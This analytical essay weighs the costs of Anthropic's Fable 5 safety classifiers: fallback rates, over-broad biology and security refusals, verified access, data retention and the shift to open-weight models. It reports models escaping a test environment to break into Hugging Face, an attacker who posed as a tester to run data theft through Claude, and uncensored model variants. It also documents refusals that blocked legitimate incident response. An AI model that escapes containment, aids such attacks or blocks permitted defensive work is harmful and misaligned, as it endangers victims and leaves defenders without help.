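At launch, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People who wanted help with writing, finance or most kinds of programming would have had to wait because of a problem that hardly concerned them.

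Anthropic's restrictions were broadest in biology, where it blocked almost everything. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach. In one test, its newest models outperformed specialized models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although they hadn't been trained for the task. Researchers need this skill for gene therapy, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too. Harmless and harmful work can also look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

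In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision. He argued that users who complained about fallback were comparing Fable 5 with an unfiltered version that was never on offer. "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos", he wrote. "The alternative is Opus." Someone who falls back to Opus for 5 percent of requests would otherwise have used Opus for all of them.

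His argument changes the baseline of the break-even calculation. The formula compares a strict safeguard with a milder one, but if no milder one was good enough in June, releasing Fable 5 with the strict safeguard should be compared with not releasing it. Against that baseline, a blocked user loses nothing and has no new reason to leave. The argument is persuasive for the launch, but less so with each month in which Anthropic could build a better classifier, and it doesn't help a user whose request Opus also refuses.

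### What the fallback rates count

Several groups published figures on how often Fable 5's classifiers fired, including Artificial Analysis (2026) and Vals AI, two firms that test AI models. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, also reported figures. Someone writing as seconds0 ran a small test in June 2026, using multiple-choice exam questions.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share flagged |
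|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% (43 of 120) |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

The last figure comes from DeepLearning.AI's article. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) mentions only "a high rate of refusals", especially on those two subjects.

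These figures are compatible because the blocks are spread very unevenly among users. If one user in twenty is a biologist who hits a block in every session, and nobody else ever does, blocks occur in 5 percent of sessions on average. Vals AI's scores show similar unevenness across subjects. Vals AI ran its tests with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, and also calculated the scores with each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, so Opus had correctly answered about 38 percent of the questions in Fable's place.

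In the test by seconds0, the classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. They also blocked 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, and none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be partly chance. Still, a safeguard that blocks every high-school biology question has a very loose bound. The computer security result does not necessarily contradict Vals AI's findings, because an exam question about security is very different from a request to find a flaw in a program.

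So most users had little reason to leave, but biologists and security professionals had a strong one. Fallback reduced their loss, because Opus 4.8 was also a leading model. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. Later in the summer, Anthropic released Opus 5, which answers biology questions without fallback, so a frustrated biologist could switch models without leaving Anthropic. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Fable 5. None of these groups counted how many people went to another company.

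### From the July classifier to Fable 5.1

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

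Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. An attacker refused by Fable 5 could therefore get the same help elsewhere. By this account, the new classifier hardly reduced harm (*a* − *b* was close to zero), so the break-even share was also close to zero. Its main benefit may have been political, if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls and restore everyone's access to the model.

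The August change was much more successful. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier blocks, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. The model remained unusable for professional biology research because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

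This is the best available measure of how loose the original safeguard was. If the retrained classifier still catches harmful and dual-use requests, as Anthropic reports, then about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were needless by the company's own later standard. Some of the remaining 15 probably were too. Anthropic kept its rule against dual-use biology and got better at recognizing such requests, which is the remedy Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals. But it did not publish how often the new classifier misses harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

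Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking, yet its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, shows fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier could explain the drop, but so could the way the card defines false positives. It defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and Anthropic does intend to block the harmless requests inside the margin. False positives could therefore fall while the total number of harmless requests blocked went up. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to fire than those of Opus 5.

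In September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models had written about 4 percent of Fable 5.1's output on its index. The earlier figure of 8 percent was a share of tasks, not text, so the lower number doesn't mean that fallback had halved since June. A short science question counts as much as a long programming job in a share of tasks, but far less in a share of text. Little had changed for professional biologists. The software company LatchBio reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the model refused every long task in the company's biology tests, and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics.

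### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI models when the models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, but the company did not yet know where it came from.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's responders used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had to rebuild the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The responders first used leading commercial models through APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The responders then ran the analysis on their own servers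 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Accounts differ on which models refused. Hugging Face's first report, on July 16, named none but referred to "providers" in the plural. Four days later, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) described a single unnamed model from one leading US company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable in a longer report on July 27 and said they had "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, names the same two. Hugging Face's later account is probably right, since it is more specific and comes from the company itself. It implies that the models did some of the work. No source names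 a second company whose models refused.

The refusals were errors by Anthropic's own standards. Its benign category includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic says its classifiers "are not intended to block these" and that any blocks are likely to be false positives within the safety margin. The classifiers probably blocked this benign task because a log of a break-in is full of commands that belong in the prohibited category.

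Falling back to Opus could not solve the problem either, because Opus was one of the models that refused. Anthropic's case for broad blocks relies on a weaker model being available to answer, but for the Hugging Face log the user had to find one elsewhere.

### Was the alternative less safe?

For Hugging Face, the alternative was arguably safer. The log referred to stolen credentials, and with GLM-5.2 neither those nor the attack data left Hugging Face's systems. If the log had gone to Fable 5, Anthropic would have kept it for 30 days under its rule for all traffic. GLM-5.2 was also good enough for the job. Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face's use of it gave attackers nothing new, since anyone could already download the model.

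Hugging Face switched to a product whose harm per use (*c* in the formula) was no higher than that of the one it left, and it lost only time. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face said how long the delay was.

Most companies could not have switched so easily. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and had the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. A hospital or a school district would more likely have gone through the log by hand while the intruder was still at work. Suppose 100 organizations suffer such break-ins and each hour of delay costs $10,000. Twenty have a local model ready and lose two hours each, for a total of $400,000. The other eighty do the work by hand and lose two days each, for a total of $38.4 million. With these invented figures, nearly all the harm comes from organizations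 with no model to switch to.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the case that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. Hugging Face was more cautious than either man in its own disclosure, writing that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

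Sacks's principle partly matches Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also says that if many widely available models can find a particular flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too, and that it wants to block only what other models cannot do. The two lead to the same conclusion about analyzing a log but differ on tasks where Fable 5 is much better than any open-weight model. The break-in provides no evidence about those tasks.

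The break-in also provides little evidence about whether safeguards stop criminals. The models involved were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test, so the attack did not have to get past a public product's safeguards. Hugging Face had at first suspected that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

### The "safety penalty"

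Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden on defenders when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the task by hand. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses more often. Talos accepts that the penalty used to be worth bearing because the leading commercial models were so much better. It argues that those models now have tighter safeguards, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in capability.

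The group proposes that security teams control their own safeguards, and compares four ways to do it:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on one's own hardware | No outside party can block the work | High cost, scarce chips and staff |
| Rent servers for a model of one's choice | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is often in short supply |
| Reroute refused requests to a local model | Keeps the best commercial models for most work | Two systems to maintain, which may read a request differently |
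| Share a model across an industry | Members set the rules | They must agree on them, and may all need it at once |

The third option is Anthropic's fallback, except that the customer controls it. It would have worked for Hugging Face, which in effect built one during the incident. Talos also advises companies to measure how often their models refuse, but it gives no refusal rate itself, so its article explains how the penalty arises but not how large it is. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Talos says it does not oppose safeguards, but wants each organization to be able to adjust them and to remove some temporarily when someone with authority approves.

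The better Fable 5 is than open-weight models, the more defenders lose when it refuses them, but the more important it also is to keep it from attackers. If open-weight models are nearly as good, refusals make little difference to either group. Work like log analysis is an exception because it helps defenders far more than attackers, so blocking it hurts defenders and has almost no benefit.

### Attackers who pose as defenders

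A developer can't simply trust users who say they are defending a network. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a data theft campaign, carried out mostly by Claude, in which the attacker repeatedly presented the work as an authorized security test. Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology, where sophisticated wrongdoers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

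One response is to judge what the model produces. An attacker would gain little from a timeline of a break-in, even if the log behind it is full of attack code, but could use a corrected version of that code. OpenAI applied this idea in its safe completions, and Anthropic's classifiers already screen answers as well as requests. Judging output works less well for trial break-ins, because an honest tester and a criminal want the same output. Anthropic acknowledges that such cases differ only in who is asking and under what authority, so the developer needs to know who the user is.

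### Verified access

Anthropic has responded by vetting security professionals through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 6, 2026, the program has had three tiers, which relax the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not on Fable.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
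| Red Team Access | Authorized trial break-ins, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | None | Up to 25 |

For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organization must give its registration details. Organizations must also protect accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, and stricter conditions apply from December 15. Red Team Access requires background checks and proof of competence, such as professional certifications or a record of finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

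A two-day target is fast for vetting but can still be too slow for a break-in. Hugging Face completed its analysis in hours, and the whole attack lasted about four days, so a company that applied on discovering it could have received approval after the intruder had gone. The program can help only those who enroll in advance, and many organizations don't think about incident response until they need it. Rob T. Lee, who co-authored security chiefs' review of the incident, made this point when he wrote that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is" in a post for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

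The program is also harder to use for organizations that hire outside help, as Hugging Face did with forensic specialists. By default, approval covers only work on an organization's own systems. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients must apply separately for each service it offers, which takes about another week. Its clients then receive finished reports but can't use the model themselves.

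Anthropic warns that even after approval, its safeguards may block permitted work in every tier. It also lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses of Defense Access, although in July it had put both in the category that its classifiers should not block for anyone. If the classifiers worked as intended, defenders would not have to prove their identity to have a log analyzed. Verification here makes up for false positives that a more accurate classifier would remove. The case for vetting is much stronger for writing exploits, where no classifier could replace it.

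Other companies run similar programs. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the incident, and Anthropic has since set up one for life scientists, who could not use Fable 5 for their research after the August update.

### Who keeps the data

Anthropic combines verification with monitoring. Starting with the launch of Fable 5, it required all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. A careful attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Stored data also makes stolen customer logins easier to detect. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

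Anthropic explained that the rule applied to organizations with "zero data retention" terms, under which it had kept nothing. Consumers were not affected, since the company already stored their conversations. Some of the organizations could not accept the change. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to carry out its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see their information. The monitoring gave such customers a reason to avoid Fable 5 even if no classifier ever blocked them.

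Anthropic announced a remedy on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 customers. The system lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff review them. No Anthropic employee has to see the data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the fall, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention in the meantime.

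The new arrangement gives customers one less reason to leave and keeps the monitoring, but it relies on them to act on the warnings. That should work well if a thief is using a bank's stolen login, since the bank wants to catch him, but it would work badly if the customer were the wrongdoer. This is presumably why Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations.

Verified users must accept data retention unless their organization has an exemption. Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available, eligible users will be able to store the data themselves. A company in Hugging Face's position could then submit a log containing stolen credentials without Anthropic storing it. However, the classifiers could still block the analysis, because the system does not change how the models behave.

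## The move to open-weight models

Hugging Face used an open-weight model because commercial models had refused much of its work. Many other organizations now use open-weight models too, and these models process most of the text on two large platforms that offer a choice of models. The evidence suggests that this growth is mainly due to price rather than refusals, although the platforms' figures would not include a case like Hugging Face's. If refusals were the main cause, displacement would already be happening on a huge scale.

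### How much people use open-weight models

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to several hundred models. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

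Roughly half of the open-weight tokens, or about 15 percent of all tokens, went to role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or a conversation. Refusals could well explain some of this use, since many commercial models refuse sexual or violent fiction, but the data don't show how much of the role-play a commercial model would have refused. OpenRouter's software sorted a sample of 0.25 percent of prompts into categories, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The study's PDF also counts adult material as role-play, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists it separately.

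OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 7.18 trillion tokens for one week in November 2025 and 210 trillion for a week in November 2026. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ten most used models processed 147 trillion tokens in the first week of December. A single DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion of that, and the two models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, together processed 17.3 trillion.

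Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service for businesses called AI Gateway. The April to July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

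| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put open-weight models' share of tokens below 10 percent in December 2025. In October 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70 percent. Vercel's count for June and July is conservative because it covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese labs that serve their own models.

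### New work and cheap tokens

A closed model's share can fall while its use rises. Between June and July, total tokens on Vercel's gateway grew by 59 percent. If June's total was 100, open-weight models went from 29 to 57, and all other models went from 71 to 102. Use of the other models therefore grew by more than 40 percent, even though their share fell by seven points. On OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna now process more than twice as many tokens as the whole platform did a year ago.

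In August, however, use of the other models may have fallen. Their share on Vercel dropped from 64 to 44 percent, so their use there fell unless total use grew by at least 45 percent.

Token share is also a poor measure of user share. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, process far more text than a model does when a person asks it a question. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for agents, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as the company's earlier K2.5. Token share can't be used for *s* in the break-even formula, because *s* is a share of users who all use their product equally often.

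Price explains much of the rest. Vaughan-Nichols calculated that a closed-weight token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one in August. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, costs a sixteenth of the average. The average price per token fell by 13.6 percent in July, and Vercel attributes the whole decline to companies choosing different models. The average would have stayed almost flat with June's mix of models.

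Open-weight models have also become much more capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of them three points behind the closed leader, at 60 percent of the price. Vercel thinks customers first decide how capable a model they need for a task, then look for a cheap one. On this view, "DeepSeek and Opus were never competing", and only the more recent GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 took a meaningful share of work from closed models.

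Privacy is a common reason to choose an open-weight model, but it probably explains little of the growth on the gateway. A company keeps its data private by running the model on its own hardware. Vercel's count for June and July covers requests sent to the four Chinese labs' servers, and sending data there is no more private than sending it to Anthropic. The figures mostly exclude companies that switched for privacy, and they also exclude Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

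### Which companies lost share

DeepSeek's rise started too early to be a reaction to Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 percent in April to 17 percent in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). If refusals were the main cause of the move to open-weight models, the developers with the strictest safeguards should also have lost the most.

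Google lost far more of its token share than Anthropic did. Google's share fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, and most of the lost share went to DeepSeek. The shift was concentrated in consumer applications such as personal assistants, where a cheap model is often good enough. Anthropic's share of tokens fell only from 32 to 30 percent between June and July, while its share of spending rose from 61 to 65 percent.

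This is fairly strong evidence against refusals as the main cause of the growth. But it is weak evidence about biologists and security teams, whom Fable 5's safeguards affected most. They account for so little of the gateway's traffic that all of them could have left without visibly changing the total.

Kitson reports that nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back in August, and that the model's share of the gateway's spending fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent. More of those teams moved to Opus 5 than to any other model, so much of the work stayed with Anthropic. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token and also answered biology questions without fallback, so a team that switched could have been avoiding the price, the safeguards or both.

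The programmer Simon Willison thinks cost limited Fable 5's use. He cites an index that Ramp, a business credit card company, compiles from the bills of 70,000 customers. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of these customers' spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3 percent. Fable 5 ranked third, so its share was at most 8.3 percent. On Vercel's gateway, however, Fable 5 made up about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models that month.

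Neither group is typical of AI users. OpenRouter's data exclude requests sent directly to a developer, consumer apps, and models that organizations run themselves. According to a16z's *State of AI*, OpenRouter processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's own API averaged about 8.6 trillion in October. People also use these platforms because they make switching easy. On Vercel's gateway, switching models takes one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams moved at least a tenth of their work between models in July. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model on the gateway has a half-life of six weeks. Switches caused by refusals are hard to pick out among so many others.

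### When Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 was withdrawn from June 12 to June 30, after the US government imposed export controls. The withdrawal looks like a useful test because users lost the model suddenly, for a reason unrelated to its price or quality. If many of them had moved to open-weight models, the open-weight share should have jumped during those weeks.

There is no sign that the withdrawal pushed users to open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway at 28.4 percent on June 24, in the middle of the withdrawal. The June average was 29 percent. One day's figure is weak evidence, however, and even a clear rise could have had another cause, because Z.ai had made GLM 5.2 available on June 16 and its daily use grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month.

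Fable 5 was also too new and too little used to have much visible effect. In its first four days it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Its share of spending in July, 13.2 percent, gives an upper limit on its share of tokens. Anthropic's tokens cost about 2.2 times the gateway's average that month, and Fable 5 was one of the company's more expensive models, so it processed at most about 6 percent of tokens. Few companies could have come to depend on it in four days, and they could still use Opus 4.8.

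When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned but the customers were different. That may be right, but the figure compares four days in June with all of July, and Vercel doesn't say how many teams used the model in June. Suppose 1,000 teams used it in July, and 100 of them had also used it in June. Those 100 could be most of the June users, if there were 120, or only a fifth of them, if there were 500. Vercel also doesn't say which models the teams that didn't return used instead.

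### How to isolate refusals

A better test would follow individual accounts. A gateway handles requests to many competing models, so it could record whether a model refused and which model the same account used next. Kireyev's method would then work across products, not only within a conversation. OpenRouter already records the model, the time and whether a user cancelled a request. It would also have to mark refusals and follow accounts for weeks, because someone may put up with several refusals before leaving.

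Researchers could also study what happens when a safeguard changes. In August, for example, Anthropic's retrained classifier began to block far fewer biology requests, without a similar change for cybersecurity. Researchers could compare the share of work that biology and security teams sent to other companies' models before and after the change. Suppose that share fell from 30 to 22 percent for biology teams and from 30 to 28 percent for security teams. The two-point drop common to both groups could be due to new models or prices, and the other six points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the retrained classifier.

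A developer could get a more reliable answer by giving randomly chosen accounts a slightly narrower safety margin and counting how many in each group leave. It would have to limit the trial to requests that are very unlikely to cause serious harm, but most requests that a wide margin blocks meet that condition. Any of these methods would measure *s*, but estimating *c* would still require finding out which product people chose and what happened when they used it.

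### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines how programmers responded. It compares more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using hourly records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

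The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent relative to the others in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its earlier trend, a method called synthetic control. Use of tools to bypass the block rose significantly.

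The evidence of workarounds is more convincing than the evidence that output fell. A later paper by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

Most people who got around the ban presumably did so to reach ChatGPT. The ban didn't protect them, but their harm per use was about the same as before. Such workarounds make a ban less effective but can't by themselves raise total harm. In 2023 there were few good alternatives to ChatGPT. A similar ban today would probably send more people to other models, and their safety would depend on which one they chose.

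### Age checks on pornography sites

American age-check laws resemble an AI safeguard more closely, because they leave the product available to people who prove who they are. Since Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, more than twenty states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Some sites complied, others ignored the laws, and Pornhub, the largest, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages.

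Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to estimate the effect. For each state with a law, they built a synthetic control from states without one. They registered the analysis in advance and ran it in many variants, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result. Three months after a law took effect, searches had changed as follows:

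| Searches for | Change |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPNs, which hide a user's location | +23.6% |

These percentages have different baselines, so the second row does not mean that nearly all the lost visitors moved to the other site. If that site had started with 60 searches for every 100 on the site that complied, it would have gained 29 while the other lost 51, so at most 57 percent of the lost searches could have moved there. The rest might have gone to smaller sites, or people might have used a VPN or given up.

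The study is good evidence that people switch when a close substitute is easy to reach. It doesn't show whether total harm rose. The laws aim to protect minors, but search data don't separate minors from adults. A site that ignores an age law might also be slower to remove illegal videos, which would give it a higher *c*, but Lang and colleagues measured searches, not what people saw. For AI developers, the most relevant finding may be that an identity check can drive away people who are entitled to pass it. Anthropic's verification program asks individuals for a photo ID, and a security analyst who dislikes that can use an open-weight model without showing ID.

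### How safe the alternatives are

The harm from switching to an open-weight model depends on how the model was trained and where it runs. A developer or hosting company that runs the model can still monitor its use and cut off a user.

| | Closed model run by its developer | Open-weight model run by a host | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The user cannot remove them | The user cannot remove them, but can look for a host with a modified version | The user can run a modified version |
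| Separate classifiers | The developer can add them | The host can add them | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | By the developer | By the host | None |
| Withdrawal | Possible for everyone at once | Possible for that host's customers | Impossible once downloaded |

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users within days of its release. But Z.ai published GLM 5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so copies would remain in use even if the company stopped distributing it.

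Most of the open-weight use in Vercel's data falls in the middle column. A business that moved its customer-service assistant from Google to DeepSeek still uses a model that the developer can monitor and change. Token counts don't show whether DeepSeek watches for misuse as carefully as Google does.

Al Hasan and Biswas's audit showed that trained refusals vary widely among open-weight models. The gap is larger between original models and versions modified to refuse less. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) surveyed 8,608 public repositories of such versions and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2 percent.

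The number of repositories overstates the number of different models, because people often repackage the same one in several sizes and formats. The top 5 percent of providers also account for more than 60 percent of downloads. But a wrongdoer needs only one good model, and models that are cheap to run are easy to find, because more than half of the repositories use a file format designed for consumer hardware.

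Sokhansanj's averages give a rough idea of the break-even share for people who want harmful help. Suppose a commercial model complies with 19.2 percent of their requests, and a stricter safeguard halves that to 9.6 percent. If everyone who leaves switches to a modified model that complies with 80 percent, the break-even share is 9.6/70.4, or about 14 percent. If the safeguard cut compliance only to 18 percent, the break-even share would be 1.9 percent.

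The harm a model enables depends on its ability as well as its compliance. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as versions with 70 billion, but a small model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may give useless instructions. The best closed models also stay ahead in ability for a while. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

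So the break-even share changes over time. When a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, a wrongdoer who leaves has nowhere else to get it, so a strict safeguard does little harm by driving him away. Once a modified open-weight model has the same ability, *c* rises and the break-even share falls. The safeguard on the closed model also prevents less harm, because some of the people it stops will get the same help elsewhere. A developer that sets a wide margin at release has good reason to review it every few months.

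Sokhansanj's tests don't cover the risks to honest users, such as insecure code or worse medical advice. An employee who switches without permission may also send confidential data to a company the employer has never vetted.

Developers of open-weight models can also restrict access. Z.ai limited access to GLM-5.3, a successor to the model Hugging Face used, although OpenRouter's customers still ran 3.72 trillion tokens through it in the first week of December. If more developers did the same, *c* would rise more slowly for new abilities. The restrictions would have less effect on abilities that older models such as GLM-5.2 already have, because people who need an unrestricted model could still use those.

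## Prediction sets with a distribution-free guarantee

Developers set a chat model's refusals and a classifier's safety margin largely by judgment, and they can rarely say how far the resulting bound lies above the true risk. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets the user choose the level of caution exactly. It gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, and it holds even for bad models.

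Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. An ordinary model names only B, while a conformal model returns both B and D, so the doctor knows to order a test that tells those two apart. When the model is unsure, the set may contain all four diseases, which is no help. A doctor who keeps getting such sets may stop reading them and rely on unaided judgment, which could be less safe.

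### Building a prediction set

The method needs a trained model and *n* further cases with known answers, which the model has not seen. It then takes three steps:

1. Score each of these held-out cases by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a right answer rated at 80 percent scores 0.2.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
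3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and return each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With a 95 percent guarantee (α = 0.05) and 19 held-out cases, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 7 percent. For a patient with probabilities of 75 percent for B, 15 percent for D, 6 percent for A and 4 percent for C, the set contains B and D.

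With 18 held-out cases, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The threshold is then infinite, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. The prediction set must therefore include every answer, so going from 19 held-out cases to 18 expands the list from two diseases to all four.

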